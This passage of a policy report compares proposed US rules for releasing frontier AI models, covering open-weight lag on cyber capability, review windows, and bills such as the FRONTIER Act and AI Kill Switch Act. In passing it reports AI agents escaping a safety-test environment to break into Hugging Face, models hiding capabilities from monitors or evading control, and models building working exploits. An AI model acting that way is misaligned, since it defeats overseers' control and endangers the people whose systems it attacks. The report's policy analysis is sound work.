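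That index covers general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag on hacking for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, gives a July estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the gap was somewhat longer on long, multi-stage attacks than on narrow tasks. Moonshot's decision to remove hacking data is another reason not to apply K3.1 Pro's 64-day figure to cyber.

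The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be training on material that resembles the public tests.

The best current estimate of the lag in hacking ability is therefore six to seven months, and the lag may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports estimates of up to nine months, because Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have improved their defences against distillation.

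### What a 30-day wait buys

Suppose defenders get a new model 30 days before the public does. If foreign developers learn mainly by distilling models after launch, a downloadable equivalent also arrives 30 days later than it otherwise would. If they are progressing independently, its arrival date doesn't change. A wait of R days therefore delays the downloadable equivalent by at most R days.

The table compares the better case for review with Anthropic's 135-day limit for publishing a flaw's details. The last column shows how long users would have to install a fix released on the 135th day.

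| Lag | Days until a downloadable equivalent, no wait | With a 30-day wait | Days left to install the fix, without and with the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days (K3.1 Pro, general ability) | 64 | 94 | None in either case |
| 6 months (hacking) | 183 | 213 | 48 and 78 |
| 7 months (hacking) | 213 | 243 | 78 and 108 |
| 9 months (if the lag grows) | 274 | 304 | 139 and 169 |

At a six-month lag, the extra 30 days give users over 60% more time to install the fix, which helps a hospital that updates its systems once a quarter. But this benefit depends entirely on defenders having the model during the wait, and they don't have it during the government's early-access window. The table also suggests that slowing foreign developers may help more than review does. If chip controls and better defences against distillation lengthen the lag from six months to nine, they add about 90 days.

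Review doesn't stop attackers from using models they can already download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after Mozilla had published the fixes but before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. According to TechInformed, UK AISI and CAISI concluded in July that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it was directed at a target and given initial access.

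GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September, took over the British institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, something GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and that the simulation can't show whether the model would evade a capable security team. If the six-to-seven-month lag holds, people will be able to download a similarly capable model in March or early April 2027. Thirty more days of review would have delayed that to early May at the latest. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", which would help them against attacks using downloaded models as well as hosted ones.

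### Would allies accept American review?

Testing did not cause the June crisis. The British institute had helped to test Fable 5 before launch, and foreign politicians objected only when the model became unavailable. Christakis sees the intervention as AI safety enforcement, which Europe has long supported in principle, and blames how officials carried it out, with a 90-minute ultimatum, undisclosed evidence and no notice to allies. He also argues that Europe would only weaken its own defenders by giving up models that are so good at finding flaws. A review that gave notice and delayed everyone equally would leave allies with less reason to switch to sovereign or open-weight models.

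Early access to American models has sometimes favoured Americans. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, and for a few weeks in September the White House kept new models from British testers. Neither restriction involved an export order.

Governments can bargain over that, as the British did. The think tank GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls for a permanent transatlantic forum, because otherwise similar conflicts will recur with each more capable model. Röttger's contracts could help too, but only if Washington backs them, because Anthropic would still have to obey the Commerce Department even if it had promised a German bank continued service.

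Review might even attract foreign customers. A bank in Frankfurt could reasonably prefer a model that government experts have tried to break over one that no independent party has examined. At present the bank would have to trust that this testing took place, because the White House keeps its framework private and CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Publishing even short summaries of the results would give allies a reason to trust American models, and Chinese developers would find it hard to offer the same assurance.

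### Testing weights before anyone can download them

Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December. On Raschka's index, Ergo matches Fable 5, the model that officials forced offline in June after Amazon researchers got past some of its safeguards. The index measures general ability, so Ergo may be much worse at hacking than Fable 5, but nobody can recall the published weights. Amazon is not one of the five developers with announced CAISI agreements, and it is unclear whether any US agency tested Ergo before publication.

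An American developer could fit in a review at little expense by releasing a model the way Moonshot does, first as a hosted service and later as downloadable weights. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after the hosted version. Officials could test the model during such a gap while customers were already paying to use it, so the review would delay only the weights.

Testers would have to examine the model in the form an attacker would use, with its refusals removed and after some extra training on hacking tasks. Sometimes they won't need to remove the refusals, because the model will already help. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

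Officials could then compare the result with the best hacking model that people can already download, and ask for a delay only if the new model is clearly better. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro scores 81%, below DeepSeek's 85.7%, so Moonshot could publish it at once. The uncut version scores 90.5% and would have to wait until defenders had used it. A government would need its own test, since Moonshot wrote the one behind these numbers.

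A broader rule could easily backfire. If every American open-weight release had to wait and Chinese ones did not, customers who need a downloadable model would have another reason to choose a Chinese one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, while the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has said that the administration wants to support American open-source AI. Under the narrower rule, mandatory review would rarely conflict with that support for now, because Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index.

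The US can't delay the release of Chinese model weights, but it can test the hosted version of a model as soon as it appears and warn defenders. It had less than two weeks to do that with K3.1 Pro.

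## What rules could replace the informal arrangement?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the release of frontier models. Members of Congress, AI companies and advocacy groups have proposed several, while the White House has relied on a voluntary accord with six companies. None of the three bills compared here would make every developer wait for government approval. Two would let officials shut down a model they judge dangerous. The third would require developers to submit models before release but let them decide whether to launch.

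### Six choices

Any such law has to settle six questions:

1. Who is covered? The trigger can be compute, capability, revenue or a mix, and each misses some models.
2. Who tests? It could be a government agency, a private firm that the developer pays, or the developer itself.
3. Can the tester, or an official acting on the results, block a release?
4. What happens if a deadline passes without an answer?
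5. Who has to prove the case? Either the developer shows that the model is safe enough, or officials show that it is dangerous.
6. Can a court review the decision, and how soon?

The burden of proof matters a great deal because tests can rarely prove that a model is safe. Requiring strict proof of safety would stop every release, while blocking only models proven dangerous would let through any model whose dangers the testers missed.

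### The proposals so far

The broadest of the three bills is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It combines public reporting, private verification and a power for the commerce secretary to suspend a model. The bill followed a 269-page discussion draft that the two members released in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

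On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a serious incident. That month Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) in the US Senate. It would require developers to give the NSA each frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release.

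None of the three has become law. The law firm King & Spalding thought in July that Warner's bill was unlikely to pass in its current form this session (*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The November elections favoured candidates who back AI regulation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, so the next Congress may be more receptive.

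Companies have also proposed rules. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in early June, and Anthropic followed about a week later with a plan for mandatory testing. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic has said it will rewrite part of the bill.

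| Proposal | Who tests | Power to stop a model | If officials miss a deadline | Who has to prove the case | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private firms | Yes, for "imminent catastrophic risk" | The temporary order lapses | Commerce Department | After a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody before release | Yes, after an incident | The order stays in force | Not specified | Appeal within 60 days |
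| Warner's bill | NSA | No | Not specified | Nobody, since advice is voluntary | No review process |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | No | The developer can launch | Nobody, since CAISI can't block | No block to review |
| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators without a licence | Yes, through a court | The model stays available | Government | A court decides first |

### When officials don't answer

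Suppose officials order a developer to withdraw the imaginary model Heron on 1 March and then do nothing more.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary's provisional order lasts at most 45 days, so Heron comes back on 15 April. The secretary can't issue another on the same facts.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Heron's developer has 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider, and does so on 2 March. If the department doesn't reply within five days, the request counts as refused. The order has no expiry date, so Heron then stays offline until officials lift it or a court intervenes.

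OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to test the most capable models before launch, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could launch if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. Khan (2026) concludes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, that this requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

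At one evaluation per model, CAISI's recent pace would cover about 18 of the 25 or so top models that its partner companies may produce each year. Under OpenAI's rule, the other seven would launch untested. If models instead had to wait for CAISI's response, CAISI would eventually test all of them, but the queue would grow by seven a year. After 12 months, a new model would wait 7/18 of a year, or nearly five months. These figures are rough, but either rule would work badly without more testers.

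If a developer can release a model when the government misses its review deadline, the developer gains by handing over documents late, so the review period should start only when testers have everything they need. If the developer must instead wait for an answer, officials can block the model by doing nothing and never have to write down reasons a judge could examine.

Under American drug law, a company may begin a clinical trial if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, but it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. AI law could similarly, and reasonably, let a developer release a hosted model if the government misses its review deadline, since officials can still restrict the model later. Open weights should wait until the tests are done, perhaps with one fixed extension of the deadline.

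King & Spalding points out that Warner's bill doesn't cover what happens if the NSA is still testing a model after 21 days. The developer's only duty is to provide access, so it could presumably launch on schedule. A developer that didn't provide access would get seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over before facing a fine of at least $100,000 for every day the model was on sale without the NSA's guidance. A slow agency would therefore make the fine larger.

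### Who tests, and who pays them

The FRONTIER Act would require licences for testers but not for the models. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation approved by the Commerce Department, and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough that the benefits of its models outweigh the risk of catastrophe, and send its report to the company and the department at the same time.

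Verifiers would report at least every six months, on a schedule unrelated to launches. At Anthropic's recent pace, two or three top models could come out between reports. The bill would partly make up for this by requiring a verifier to report within seven days if it decides its earlier finding no longer holds, and by letting the department demand an extra assessment at any time. Verifiers would also have to examine models that the company uses only internally, which a review tied to launch would miss.

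Gabriel Weil objects to letting companies choose and pay their own verifiers, because a verifier that wants more business has a reason to grade gently. He proposes compulsory insurance instead, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster has a reason to be strict, although few insurers could cover a loss in the hundreds of billions.

The bill's drafters evidently saw the problem, since they included conflict-of-interest rules and annual reports to Congress on the verifiers' independence. A verifier can also lose its licence if the models it passed turn out to be inadequately protected. But the bill makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves wilful misconduct, which removes one of the strongest reasons to be careful.

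Khan suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover. Under Warner's bill, the NSA would do the testing, and a new board of officials and outside experts at NIST would decide which abilities count as a serious risk. Operators of critical infrastructure could use a secure site to try a model against their own systems before its public release. Handing over a model's weights would add to the risk of theft.

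### Stopping a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model only for an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons or cyberattacks, certain crimes committed without human oversight, or a model evading control.

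The power covers development and internal use as well as release, so officials could stop a model before launch. But they would not routinely see new models early. Developers would publish their safety reports at or before launch, so a verifier's warning would often be the secretary's best source of information.

A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both if the danger is too imminent. The company can then ask for a hearing, at which the department must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, but can be renewed. The company can ask a court to overturn an order as arbitrary or unlawful only once the order is final.

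The June ban on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended without a judge reviewing it, unless Anthropic had raised a constitutional claim. Anthropic would still have been better off, because the order would have had to describe the danger and set criteria for lifting it, and Congress would have received a copy within three days. The public might have learned less, since the bill requires the department to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

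The bill would also make these orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still improvise bans on other grounds, as Lutnick did in June when he cited the risk from foreign military intelligence. The clause also makes unauthorised actions "unenforceable", but that wouldn't help a company in OpenAI's position, since nobody had to enforce the request to limit GPT-5.6.

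The AI Kill Switch Act has no role before release because officials can act only after an incident. Some incidents need no victims, such as a model hiding a capability from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. The bill excludes events during structured testing, so OpenAI could have argued that its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a safety test, didn't count. Homeland Security could reply that the test was no longer controlled once the agents escaped its environment.

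Lieu and Moran's bill would give the government control of the shutdown switch, while Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wants companies to keep control. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a shutdown mechanism in any advanced model sold in the US. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill could still pass by a regular vote.

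Anthropic's proposals differ in how hard they would make it to block a model. Its June plan, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, Khan reports. Under the October draft, officials would have to convince a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a failed test would be evidence but not enough on its own. The court requirement would protect developers from a repeat of June. Officials would need their case ready before they could act, although American judges can issue temporary orders quickly in an emergency.

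### What happens to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on AI developers about safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years, but the July text sets no end date. State attorneys general could still get the federal reports and sue to enforce the federal duties.

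OpenAI's blueprint would also override the states, and Khan warns that under it Congress could block working state laws years before federal testing methods exist. The FRONTIER Act could leave a similar but shorter gap. Its ban on state rules would take effect immediately, but developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, and verification would begin up to a year after the department licensed the first verifier. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal equivalent takes effect.

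Reporting duties might change little in substance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft's framework requirements closely tracked state law. Anthropic's October draft would override some state laws too, and the company has conceded that the wording was "not precise enough".

### The White House's accord

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent committee of its board supervise the rest.

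None of these layers involves government approval, and the accord doesn't give officials access to the models. There is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and other technology firms attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

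The accord applies at an earlier stage than Executive Order 14409, because it covers training and asks companies to make sure their models don't break into systems unintentionally. On 3 December the companies agreed to have their auditors and internal teams in place by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, CNA reported. Each company also "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

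The administration also has a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the US stock-market regulator. It has 120 days to report and was already at work in late October, so the report should arrive by late February 2027. The task force could recommend requiring government approval before release, but a general power to approve releases would need an act of Congress.

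The accord allows for its measures to become law. King & Spalding reports that leading AI companies have proposed another option, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed with industry. The industry would set up a body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers, which is private but answers to a federal regulator. Unlike the accord, this body could discipline its members.

Congress is writing its bills without having seen the August framework. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that lawmakers need the full text to turn guardrails into law.

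### The dispute over a gate

Supporters of a statutory power to block models argue that without one, officials could improvise again, as they did in June. A statute would at least require reasons, deadlines and an eventual hearing before a judge. Supporters also argue that some harms are too large to compensate afterwards. They disagree about whether failing a test should be enough to block a model.

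Other proposals would rely mainly on disclosure and liability. OpenAI's blueprint combines mandatory tests, public reports and annual audits with legal responsibility for severe harms. Liability doesn't require anyone to predict which model will be dangerous, because a company that expects to pay for the damage has reason to be careful. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. Khan also notes that the blueprint states the liability rule in a single principle and leaves the details to Congress. Anthropic's earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* also relied on disclosure, and would have required large developers to write and follow a safety plan before release.

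In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a different kind of disclosure, in which companies would have to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This could show officials that progress inside laboratories is speeding up, which a check at launch would reveal too late. The proposal is not a bill in Congress.

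Opponents of any required clearance doubt that officials can improve on the companies' judgement. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, regards even testing regimes as unnecessary or harmful, according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*. In opposing Kennedy's bill, Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. Paul's objection is strong against a rule for AI in general but much weaker against the House bills, whose compute and cost thresholds would exclude ordinary medical software.

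Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Safety advocates said Anthropic's October draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, makes a narrower complaint about the FRONTIER Act. It interprets the bill as requiring a federal report within 72 hours whenever a model escapes its test environment, even if nobody is harmed, but letting officials step in only over much larger dangers. The department would see many warning signs that it had no power to act on, though it could order a new assessment of the largest developers.

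In an open letter published on 28 July, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI research, the Center for AI Safety reported. They argue that no company or country can easily slow down alone, so each would need a way to check that the others were slowing too. No release rule would provide this. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary halt the development of a single dangerous model, but it has no mechanism for slowing the whole industry.
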